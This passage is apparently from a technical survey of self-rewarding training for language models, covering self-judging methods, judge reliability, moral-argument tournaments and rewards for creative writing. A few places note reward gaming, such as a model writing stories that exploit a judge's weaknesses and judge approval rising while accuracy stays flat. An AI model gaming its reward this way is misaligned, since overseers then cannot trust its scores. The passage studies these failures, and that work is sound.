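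Zhou and colleagues found that the two judges disagreed on about half of the new pairs in each round of self-rewarding training, as often as two unrelated judges would. The stated verdicts were probably the main cause, since for Mistral-7B they were right only about 50% of the time on a benchmark of labelled comparisons, no better than guessing.

Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR) uses a pair for DPO only if both judges choose the same response. When one judge gives its choice a probability above 0.7, an added loss moves the other judge towards that choice. To reduce order effects, SCIR averages the stated verdict over two wordings of the question and both orders of the responses.

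Agreement is useful only if the judges make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they are both right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so 84% of the pairs they agree on are labeled correctly. If one judge's verdicts are random, that figure is only 70%, the same as the other judge's accuracy alone. Training the judges to agree could also make them share mistakes, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. That doesn't seem to have happened with SCIR. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of the verdicts they agreed on rose from round to round with SCIR and fell with ordinary self-rewarding.

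These are the results for Mistral-7B after three rounds, as win rates against GPT-4 Turbo corrected for length:

| Source of the preference labels | Before training | After training | Average response length after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated verdicts | 10.65 | 10.74 | 1,192 |
| Implicit preferences | 10.66 | 14.15 | 1,390 |
| External reward model | 10.18 | 15.91 | 1,291 |
| SCIR | 10.81 | 24.92 | 1,941 |

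SCIR did much better than the alternatives, including a reward model trained on outside preference data. The filter accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without it, the model still improved from 18.49% to 22.43%, compared with 24.92% with the filter. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 36%, so the training changed how the model responds to everyday requests without changing how well it solves math problems.

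### ConsistRM: pooling verdicts over samples and rounds

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train the judge itself. The model receives a request and two responses, writes a critique and gives a verdict $y$, which is −1 if it prefers the first response and +1 if it prefers the second. It does this eight times for each pair. ConsistRM averages the eight verdicts, then adds the average of the pseudo-labels $\hat{y}^{(i)}$ that the same pair received earlier in training. The sign of the total becomes the new pseudo-label:

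$$\hat{y} = \text{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + \text{mean}\big(\hat{y}^{(0)}, \hat{y}^{(1)}, \dots\big)\right)$$

A verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't. If the total is 0, ConsistRM abstains and every verdict on that pair gets a reward of 0. ConsistRM then trains the model on these rewards with GRPO.

Suppose five of the first eight verdicts favour the second response. Their average is 0.25, so the pseudo-label is +1. The next time the pair comes up, only three of eight favour the second response. The new average is −0.25, but the earlier label adds 1, so the total is 0.75 and the label remains +1. ConsistRM now penalises the model for the verdict that most of its samples support. Only a unanimous vote for the first response would bring the total to 0, and even then ConsistRM would abstain instead of reversing the label.

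Early labels therefore have a lot of influence, which protects training from sudden drift but also preserves early mistakes. The protection seems to matter more, since a judge trained without the memory of earlier labels ended up slightly worse than the untrained one.

ConsistRM also uses an embedding model to compare the eight critiques, and gives another 0.1 to those most similar to the others if their verdict matches the pseudo-label. An embedding of a whole critique can miss a single false sentence, but the bonus is too small to outweigh the reward for the verdict.

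Liang and colleagues tested the judges on five benchmarks of labelled comparisons. The table gives the average for Qwen3-8B, along with its scores on a set of human preferences from an online chatbot arena and on JudgeBench, which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge is right in both orders:

| Training | Five-benchmark average | Chatbot preferences | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 63.8 | 54.3 |
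| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5 | 65.4 | 55.4 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 71.7 | 65.0 | 56.8 |
| ConsistRM without the critique reward | 72.2 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| ConsistRM without memory | 70.4 | 63.1 | 54.8 |
| Full ConsistRM | 73.5 | 67.7 | 56.9 |

ConsistRM scored a point higher than training on human labels, but this doesn't show that its labels are better than human ones. The lead came from its critique reward, which the baseline with human labels didn't have. With pooled verdicts alone, ConsistRM scored 72.2, slightly below that baseline.

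Liang and colleagues also used human labels to filter the pairs before training. They removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, which left about 12,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B. A developer without labels could remove all the unanimous pairs, but couldn't pick out the ones with correct verdicts.

Within those limits, the judge seems to have become more consistent and more accurate. The share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 92% over 320 training steps. The starting figure is surprisingly high, given that the pairs the model always got right had been removed from the data, so the rise is more informative than the level. Before training, Qwen3-4B judged 59.9% of pairs from two of the benchmarks correctly in both orders, compared with 61.3% after training on human labels and 65.2% after ConsistRM.

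### A tournament of moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, October 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used self-judging on a task with no ground-truth labels. The researchers wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments, assuming that a model that argues well will also judge well.

The team began with 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A large model translated each dilemma into a premise and two duties in formal logic. A program called a solver then checked that one could fulfil either duty but not both, to rule out easy compromises. The team asked a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, including utilitarianism and care ethics.

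The model writes eight answers to each prompt and then judges them in a tournament. It compares each of the 28 possible pairs in both orders, which makes 56 judgments. It considers 15 aspects of argument quality, but only its overall preference affects the reward. If that preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.

A statistical model turns the results into a strength $s_i$ for each answer. The probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is

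$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu e^{s_j}}$$

where $\nu$ is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. With $\nu = 1.5$, two equally strong answers would each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. An answer's reward is its strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others in its group. Its advantage is that reward minus the average reward of the other seven. The update applies only to the visible answer and not to the reasoning before it.

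De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on three outside benchmarks. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that change with the order of the options | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Moral sycophancy: siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Replies that accept the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
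| Correct choice of a fable's moral | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive, and its verdicts depended much less on the order of the options. Its moral judgment did not improve on any of the other measures. It still tended to side with the narrator when the other party to the conflict told the story. It also accepted the user's framing somewhat more often and chose the right moral for a fable less often.

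The increase in accepted framing is less certain than the drop on fables, because the model scored its own replies for framing. Scoring by a separate 31-billion-parameter judge model also showed an increase, of 4.3 points, but it put the share of original replies that accepted the framing at 54.3%, compared with 5.2% under the model's own scoring. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, though the same pattern appeared in two variants, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the reasoning.

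Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, the model's arguments began to sound more certain and made fewer concessions. It used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "even if" less often. Of the features of style that changed, the judge's preference was strongest for "must" and "should", which suggests that the tournament rewarded arguments for sounding certain.

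This kind of consistency doesn't require training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four worked examples in the original model's prompt, verdict changes fell to 2.1% and sycophancy to 26.8%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies. Even randomly chosen examples cut verdict changes to 4.3%, but acceptance of the framing rose to 81.4%.

### What training did to the judge

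The writer and the judge were the same model, so training changed both. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had rated for quality. Presentation flips rose from 29.9% of pairs before training to 38.5% after it, and explicit ties rose from 3.6% to 8.8%. The judge therefore gave no usable preference on 47.3% of the pairs, up from 33.5%. On pairs it could decide both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 82%.

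The same model became more consistent at answering dilemmas but less consistent at comparing arguments, probably because the tournament rewarded its arguments and never its verdicts. Counting flips as ties kept unstable verdicts from favouring either answer, but left fewer comparisons to learn from. If the model flipped as often on its own arguments as on human-written ones, about 13 of the 28 pairs in each tournament would end without a preference.

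A larger judge would reduce this loss, though greater size mainly made the verdicts more stable. The 31-billion-parameter model left only 10.7% of pairs undecided, but its accuracy on the rest was just two points higher than the untrained small model's.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that always picks the longer response is perfectly reliable, but it is not valid if the aim is to find the better response. It gives the same verdict in every sample and when the order of the responses changes, and it can rank any number of responses without contradiction.

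Some simple arithmetic shows which errors consistency can remove. Let $d$ be the true difference in quality between responses A and B, $p$ a bonus for appearing first, $b$ a bias towards something in A itself, such as its length or its confident tone, and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The judge's score for A over B is then

$$d + b + p + \varepsilon \quad \text{when A comes first, and} \quad d + b - p + \varepsilon \quad \text{when B does}$$

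Averaging the two orders cancels $p$, and averaging many samples shrinks $\varepsilon$. The bias $b$ remains in full, because it has the same sign in every sample and in both orders. Pooling verdicts over training rounds, as ConsistRM does, also doesn't remove a bias that is there from the start.

Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate legal reasoning about human rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with each other much more than the people did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The people agreed so little that their average is a poor standard, which partly explains the low correlations. Still, the models' agreement with each other must have come from something other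 than the human standard.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced how such a bias passes into a trained model. Small models were trained either to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know", with another model's verdicts as the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model trained on that judge's verdicts then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before, although those questions were not in its training data. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges shared the bias.

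Isolated mistakes did much less damage. On training questions, a judge approved its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but the gap was only 3 points on new questions. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors matter most when they push in the same direction. It also explains why reducing random disagreement may have little effect on what a model learns in general, while a consistent bias can have a large effect.

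The model's own majority vote did better than the strict judge in these experiments, and the trained models still named about nine in ten of the capitals they had known. But those questions have right answers, and the models usually knew them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that self-judged training on mathematics problems that a model usually got wrong raised the judge's approval from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

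### Why consistency helped one judge and not the other model

ConsistRM and the moral argument study both used a model's own verdicts, but they rewarded different things. ConsistRM rewarded verdicts and then tested verdicts on benchmarks with the same kind of question as the training data. The model's pooled answer was already right in most cases. The model's errors were partly random, and pooling removes random errors.

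The moral argument study rewarded arguments and then tested moral judgment. Its judge was reasonably good at comparing arguments, choosing the one that people rated higher in 78.5% of the pairs it could decide. But the assumption that better arguments lead to better judgments did not hold. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will accept the premises in the prompt, because that is the easiest way to reach one. A more consistent judge would not prevent this, because an excellent argument can rest on a false premise.

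The training also didn't directly reward stable verdicts on dilemmas. Verdicts became more stable as a side effect of a more decisive style. Stability might be a useful sign that a model has thought a dilemma through, but it can also come from committing to a view more firmly.

The two studies also set different standards. ConsistRM had to match recorded preferences, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns may be a poor measure of quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that judges blind to the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. ConsistRM's gains might therefore come partly from better imitating what raters tend to like.

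The same paper distinguishes changes that should not affect a verdict from changes that should, and notes that research on judges has mostly tested the former. For example, a model might be asked whether to tell a friend about her partner's affair. Its answer should not depend on whether "tell her" is listed first or second, but it probably should change if the model learns that the couple separated a year ago. A model that says "tell her" in every case would pass the first test and fail the second, and rewarding it for agreeing with itself would only make that answer more likely.

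## Creative writing: why the most typical text is not the best

Fiction does not fit the argument for rewarding agreement, which is that correct answers match each other while wrong ones vary. Good stories differ from one another, and the features many samples share are often clichés. Readers also disagree about which stories are good, so even if a program could count a majority, it is unclear what that majority would be evidence of.

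### Five openings to one prompt

Suppose a model receives the request "Write a story" five times and begins as follows (the openings are invented):

1. Elias had kept the lighthouse for thirty years, and the lamp had never once gone out.
2. The old keeper climbed the lighthouse stairs at dusk, as his father had before him.
3. On the night the lighthouse went dark, Mara found the letter.
4. My sister sold our mother's piano to a man who only wanted the keys.
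5. The town council voted six to five to apologise to the river.

A model that compares meanings might group the three lighthouse openings together. EMPO rewards a response with its group's share of the samples, so each lighthouse opening would get 0.6 and the other two would get 0.2 each. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.82 and −1.22, so training would make the piano and river openings less likely. If the comparison model matched no two openings, all five would get 0.2 and the model being trained would learn nothing from them. Semantic voting would probably discard the piano and river openings before the vote. None of these outcomes depends on the quality of the lighthouse openings.

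Real models behave much like this one. Of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, 88.3% contain at least one of 11 words, among them "lighthouse", "keeper", "Elias" and "Mara". This agreement among the samples reflects a habit of the models that novelists don't share. "Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. Even among the stories used to train OLMo 3 on instructions and feedback, only 3.8% contain any of the 11 words.

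A second model is unlikely to correct the habit. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes sameness within one model's samples from sameness across independently trained models, and creative writing suffers from both. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) measured sameness across models, using prompts and stories from an online forum for amateur writers. Their annotators read a story and decided which of two others had a narrative more like it. When a model had written the first story, they chose a different model's story over a human one 91.1% of the time.

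More surprisingly, when the first story was human-written, annotators judged a model's story closer to it than another person's in 72.7% of cases. That figure rests on only 11 comparisons, but a much larger automated test put it at 69%. The bland summary in the earlier example had the same property. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative, which is the kind of text that a vote by similarity selects. Showing the models all the earlier stories and asking for one as different as possible changed little.

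### Whose taste a majority would record

Readers can still enjoy a typical story. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, paired ten winning entries from a flash-fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote on the same premises. Readers generally enjoyed the model's stories more. The paper argues that these stories are kitsch, meaning competent, conventional work that relies on emotions most people share. Training on next words favours frequent continuations, and training on human feedback favours what raters like.

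Whether readers found the model's story kitschier depended on how they defined kitsch. Those who defined it as emotionally charged writing picked the model's story 85.1% of the time, while those who defined it as bad art picked it 31.8% of the time.

A reader may well like the first lighthouse story they read, but the second will seem repetitive. A rater who scores stories one at a time cannot notice the repetition.

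Readers also look for different things. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, modelled the preferences of 101 readers over 1,471 stories by people and machines, and found two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gives most weight to readability and rich language. The other, mostly experts, cares more about how themes develop, rhetorical variety and changes of feeling. The researchers think this difference explains why some studies find AI fiction better than human fiction and others find it worse. A majority label from a panel containing both groups would partly depend on which group had more members.

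Even within a broad public, individual ratings carry little information about a book. In *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025), differences between books explained about 3.5% of the variation in 566,121 Goodreads ratings, and differences between readers explained about 30%. The 30% overstates the disagreement because it measures how generous each reader is, and a generous reader can rank books in the same order as a harsh one. The 3.5% is more informative, and it rose to 7.7% among experienced reviewers. But these were mostly published books, and readers would presumably agree more if the sample included incompetent writing.

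### Rewarding a writing model for its own confidence

A reward based on the model's confidence avoids some of these problems, because it involves no vote and no matching of texts. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried it on writing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on curated texts, froze a copy of the result, and rewarded the model for writing what the copy found probable. If the copy gives the next word $v$ a probability of $\pi_s(v \mid s)$ after the text $s$, the reward for that word is

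$$r(v) = \log \pi_s(v \mid s)$$

and a response earns the average over its words (strictly, its tokens).

Suppose the story so far ends with "The keeper opened the door and found the room", and the copy gives "empty" a probability of 0.6, "dark" 0.3 and "singing" 0.1. The rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If the model in training chooses word $v$ with probability $\pi(v)$, its expected reward is a weighted average of these numbers, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest item:

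$$\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi_s(v \mid s) \le \max_v \log \pi_s(v \mid s)$$

The two sides are equal only if the largest item has all the weight. A model that chooses the three words 60%, 30% and 10% of the time scores −0.90 on average, while one that always writes "empty" scores −0.51. Barring ties, the best strategy in every context is to write the most probable next word. Wang and colleagues call this triviality bias.

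The derivation covers one word at a time and omits the penalty for drifting from a reference model. If the reference is the frozen copy and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the exact solution raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the three words end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. The researchers used $\beta = 0.001$, which gives a power of 1,001 and leaves almost no probability for "dark" or "singing". The same sharpening applies to every word of the story. Training stopped well short of that point after 1,000 steps, but the model's word choices became steadily more predictable.

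### A bonus for what good writing taught the model

The correction compares the writing-tuned copy with the same model before it saw the curated texts. If $\pi_b$ gives the untuned model's probabilities, the new reward is

$$r(v) = \log \pi_s(v \mid s) + k\,\big(1 - \pi_s(v \mid s)\big)^{\lambda} \log \frac{\pi_s(v \mid s)}{\pi_b(v \mid s)}$$

with $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$. The last logarithm is positive for words that the tuning made more likely and negative for words it made less likely. The factor before it almost removes the correction for words that are nearly certain anyway.

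Suppose the untuned model gave "empty" a probability of 0.65 and "singing" 0.02. The likely word then earns

$$\log 0.6 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times \log \frac{0.6}{0.65} = -0.51 - 0.04 = -0.55$$

and the unlikely one earns

$$\log 0.1 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times \log \frac{0.1}{0.02} = -2.30 + 3.91 = 1.61$$

"Singing" now wins easily because tuning on curated writing made it five times as likely. Rarity alone would not raise its score. If the untuned model had also given it a probability of 0.1, the correction would be zero and the total would stay at −2.30.

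However, the argument about weighted averages holds for any fixed score per word, so the corrected reward also has a single best word in each context. In the example, a fully trained model would always write "singing". The correction changes which word is best but does not make variety optimal. Wang and colleagues argue separately that varied text receives a higher reward, but their argument uses the absolute value of the last logarithm, so it treats words that the tuning made less likely as if they received a bonus. They did observe that the model's choices narrowed more slowly with the correction than without it.

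The scores for literature and arts come from WritingBench, a set of writing tasks on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judge:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Literature and arts score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0 |
| Supervised training on curated writing | 63.1 |
| Supervised training, then the confidence reward | 64.6 |
| Supervised training, then the corrected reward | 67.8 |

Supervised training accounted for 9.1 of the 13.8 points. The plain confidence reward added a little here, but it lowered the score of DeepWriter-8B, an existing writing model, from 70.6 to 69.6, while the corrected reward raised it to 74.2. For LongWriter-8B, another writing model, the two rewards did almost equally well, raising the score from 52.0 to 56.7 and 57.1. The judge assessed each text separately, so these scores don't measure whether the models' stories became more different from one another.

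In a closer test of whether the reward favors the right sentences, three large models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. The corrected reward placed 35.8% of them among the top-ranked sentences of their text, compared with 20.7% for confidence alone, so it is a better signal but still misses most of the sentences the models picked.

The paper's claim that these gains come "without external supervision" needs qualifying, because the method takes its idea of good prose from a collection of 20,000 high-quality texts. Half of them went into the supervised training. The other half supplied the prompts for reinforcement learning, along with a reference text for each prompt that joined the model's own eight attempts in the GRPO group. The reference text raises the average that the attempts have to beat, but it matters only moderately, since the literature score was still 66.6 without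 it. The writing used in the supervised training matters more, because the correction measures what that writing changed. The method still has the real advantage of needing no judge or preference labels during training.

### Rewards for variety

Other groups reward difference directly. DARLING, a method from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, groups a prompt's responses by meaning and multiplies each one's quality score $Q_i$ by the share of the other responses that differ from it. For $G$ responses, of which $n_i$ are in the same group as response $i$, the reward is essentially

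$$r_i = Q_i \cdot \frac{G - n_i}{G - 1}$$

Among the five openings, each lighthouse story has a variety factor of 0.5, and the piano and river stories each have 1. If all five are equally good, those two each get twice the reward of a lighthouse story. Unlike EMPO's reward, the variety factor falls as a group's share of the samples rises.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 5.28 distinct responses on a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Training on quality alone cut the average to 2.08, while DARLING left it at 5.49. A reward can therefore narrow a model's output even if it doesn't reward agreement. An AI judge also rated DARLING's creative writing higher, at 905, compared with 659 for training on quality alone and 636 for the starting model.

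A model can easily fake variety by wandering off topic, padding its answers or switching language. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore rewards difference only in responses that pass a quality threshold, which depends on how well the starting model answers the same prompt. Above the threshold, the reward increases with a response's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. If the reward used average distance instead, one outlier could raise the rewards of several near-copies. The paper takes its name from a test in which the trained model, asked 100 times for a shade of blue, named 40 different ones, compared with 18 for the starting model.

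For stories, a developer also has to decide which differences count. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) introduce DivLM, a method that rewards variety of genre, tone, style and names, again only above a quality threshold. When they rewarded distance between embeddings instead, variety of tone and style fell below its level at the start of reinforcement learning. A rival method's stories were slightly further apart by embedding distance than DivLM's, but only 1.7% of them were complete. Readers given sets of five stories rated the rival 2.95 out of 5 for diversity and 1.79 for quality, compared with 3.87 and 4.02 for DivLM. Stories from a Llama model trained with DivLM had 76% of the variety of human stories on the same prompts, measured by embeddings, up from 42% before training.

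Rewarding a particular story has another drawback, because reinforcing a creative success makes it recur. If training rewards the story about the council that apologises to the river, many later stories may also feature apologetic councils. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) call this the creative paradox in *Creative Priming*. To avoid it, they leave the story-writing model unchanged and train a second model to write a short hint for each prompt. The second model is rewarded when its hint leads to good responses that differ both from each other and from the usual ones. With this method, an average of 22.8 out of 64 responses per prompt were novel, good and distinct from each other, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two models trained directly for variety.

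All four methods use a reward model or a judge to measure quality. They need this outside measure because a story can differ from all the others by being original or by being nonsense, and counting differences cannot distinguish the two. For fiction, the outside measure may also be a rubric.

### Consistency inside a single story

Agreement is still useful within a single story. If Elias has kept the lighthouse for thirty years in the first scene and for ten in the last, many readers will take it for a mistake. How long he has worked there has one right answer, set by the earlier scenes, and a program can compare two statements of it. These are the same conditions that made agreement useful in arithmetic. In Pres and colleagues' general definition, the consistency function would compare statements from different scenes rather than whole stories.

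Plot details such as dates, names and injuries suit this kind of check best. Character is harder, because a coward who acts bravely in the last chapter may be the point of the book. A change of voice may be a mistake or may mark a new narrator. Some narrators lie, and many twists depend on an apparent contradiction that a later scene explains. Flagging every conflict would penalise the deliberate ones too, so a checker would have to read to the end and judge whether the story accounts for each one.

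Role-playing offers some evidence that responses can vary while staying in character. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to speak as a given character. One reward came from a judge that compared pairs of responses in both orders, and a second favoured responses far from their group's average. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the score for staying in the character's style rose from 4.04 to 4.99, compared with 4.88 for ordinary GRPO. Its responses to a prompt also formed slightly more clusters of meaning than with GRPO (2.27 against 1.98), but fewer than before training (3.28).

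The two rewards are hard to balance. When Cao and colleagues replaced the paired comparisons with a separate score for each response, the number of clusters rose to 7.67, but the style score fell to 4.22, apparently because the reward for variety dominated and pulled the model out of character. Even with the full method, general answer quality fell from 3.11 before training to 2.60.

Consistency seems to do little to separate good short stories from weaker ones. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for judging creative writing, examined 50 pairs of stories in which readers had preferred one to the other. The preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while incoherence did not generally distinguish the others. Current models rarely write incoherent short pieces anyway. Llama's stories already scored 0.997 out of 1 for coherence before Solati Dehkordi and Lampos trained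 it. Plots in AI fiction may even be too orderly. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites evidence that such stories over-explain their themes and favour tidy plots with a single thread.

A story in which nothing happens never contradicts itself, so maximising continuity would reward uneventful stories. Continuity makes more sense as a minimum requirement. DivLM already treats coherence this way, giving a badly incoherent story a fixed penalty and no credit for variety. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did not test long fiction, where a writer has to keep track of far more facts and there would be more contradictions between chapters to detect.

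## Rubrics, reference texts and trained judges as substitute signals

Continuity can set a minimum standard for a story, but training also needs a signal for which of two coherent stories is better. Developers can supply that signal from outside by writing criteria, collecting examples of good writing, or training a judge on people's choices between texts.

### Can a model recognise a better story than it writes?

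With written criteria, the model can still do the judging itself. This helps only if it can pick out stories that are better than its usual ones. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define this generation-verification gap formally. Let $Q(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected quality of a single response is

$$\bar{G} = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y)]$$

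If the model instead draws $N$ responses and picks its favourite, $y^*$, the expected quality is

$$\bar{V}^{(N)} = \mathbb{E}[Q(x, y^*)]$$

The gap is $\bar{V}^{(N)} - \bar{G}$.

To measure it for fiction, the researchers had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, write several stories per prompt, compare every pair and select the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then judged the selected stories, which won more than half of their comparisons even when the model had chosen from just two, and won more often when it had more to choose from. The larger model had the larger gap. This shows that a small model's choices match GPT-5.2's more often than chance, which is evidence about quality only if GPT-5.2 is a good judge of fiction.

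When the model chooses between two responses, the gap is the product of two quantities:

$$\text{Gap} = \mu\,\nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between the two responses. The other factor, $\nu$, is the judge's chance of picking the better response minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the gap is $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$. The gap disappears if all the stories become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. It turns negative if the model learns to write stories that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

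Motwani and colleagues also prove that a positive gap makes improvement possible. If training rewards a response for the comparisons it wins, and the drift penalty $\beta$ is large enough to keep the update small, expected quality rises by about $\text{Gap}/(2\beta)$. With a gap of 0.04 and $\beta = 10$, the increase is about 0.002. The proof covers one update at a time, and a reliable judge may become less reliable after each update because the model's stories change.

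### Adding one criterion at a time

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces many failures to rewards that reduce a complex aim to a single number. It presents rubrics as a partial remedy because they make the aim explicit. But in the standard method, Rubrics as Rewards, a judge reads the whole rubric and still gives each response one score. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model this way on fiction, the score rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve.

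Their alternative, Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), works as follows:

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in pairs, on one criterion at a time.
3. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats.
4. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the rubric. It carries half of the total weight, and the earlier criteria share the other half equally.

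If $k$ criteria are active and $R^{(m)}$ is a story's win rate on criterion $m$, its reward for $k > 1$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} R^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} R^{(m)}$$

Suppose the story about the council that apologises to a river competes with five others. It beats four of them on following the prompt, two on plot and three on character, which is the newest criterion. Its win rates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, and its reward is

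$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.6$$

A plain average would also give 0.6 here. If the story had instead won 0.8 on character and 0.6 on following the prompt, the plain average would stay the same but the reward would rise to 0.65.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in the group is always 0.5, and this story's advantage is 0.1. The reward can't saturate, because the judge has to rank the stories even if all of them are excellent. But a developer can't tell from the average reward whether the stories are getting better.

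Judging each criterion separately also makes the verdicts more informative. An overall verdict might favour a story for its style even though its plot is worse. When the competing stories are close in quality, one verdict on $K$ equally weighted criteria carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about any single criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion does, or about 1/169 for the 13 criteria in RcRL. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found in preliminary tests that even separate scores tended to rise and fall together when a judge gave them in the same prompt, so the judge could not distinguish fluent but derivative writing from rough but original writing. The study switched to a separate request for each quality.

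The interval of 100 steps comes from an experiment that trained each model on a single criterion. The models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

### How much the curriculum adds

On FictionBench, a benchmark in which GPT-5.2 compares pairs of stories, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat its original version 73.9% of the time. A fixed rubric with absolute scores reached 57.5%. Variants of the method show where the difference comes from:

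| Rubric | Type of reward | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One absolute score | 57.5% |
| Fixed, with criteria dropped at random | One absolute score | 65.7% |
| Fixed | Pairwise comparison | 69.6% |
| Growing | Absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Growing, without extra weight for the newest criterion | Pairwise comparison | 72.1% |
| Growing (full RcRL) | Pairwise comparison | 73.9% |
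| Growing, with a penalty for drifting | Pairwise comparison | 50.5% |

Pairwise comparison accounts for most of the gain in fiction. The growing rubric adds 4.3 points, but changing the order of its criteria can make a larger difference. Three random orders had win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, as good as or better than the researchers' order, which ran from basic skills to subtler ones. The growing rubric more clearly helps preserve variety. RcRL kept 93% of the model's initial entropy, a measure of the randomness of its word choices, throughout training, while pairwise comparison without the growing rubric fell to 83% within 300 steps.

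The last row is concerning because the penalty for drifting removed nearly all of the improvement. The model apparently has to move far from its starting point to gain much from RcRL, and nobody has checked whether the frozen judge is reliable once the model has moved that far.

People also preferred the trained model. Three annotators with professional experience of creative writing each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which. They chose RcRL's story over the original model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that training improved the stories, but it does not show that a growing rubric is better than a fixed one, because the annotators never saw stories from a model trained on a fixed rubric.

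RcRL also improved results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed marking criteria. It raised the original model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric and 13.5% for rubrics written for each question. On a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had validated, RcRL gained 25.4%, the fixed rubric 7.5% and the per-question rubrics 10.5%. The curriculum mattered more than the comparisons on HealthBench, since a growing rubric with absolute scores gained 13.4% overall and 23.9% on the subset. Motwani and colleagues point out that a criterion such as listing a treatment's side effects is easy to check, so absolute scores work better than they do for fiction.

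### Who wrote the rubric

The paper describes RcRL as needing no human annotations and no stronger judge. This is true of the training loop, but someone had to write the rubric, probably the researchers, since Motwani and colleagues call it "hand-specified" and name no author. Its 13 fiction criteria include showing instead of telling, subtle themes, an engaging hook and some unresolved mystery. Many writing teachers would agree with them, but a fable that states its moral would do badly on several, and so would a farce without emotional depth.

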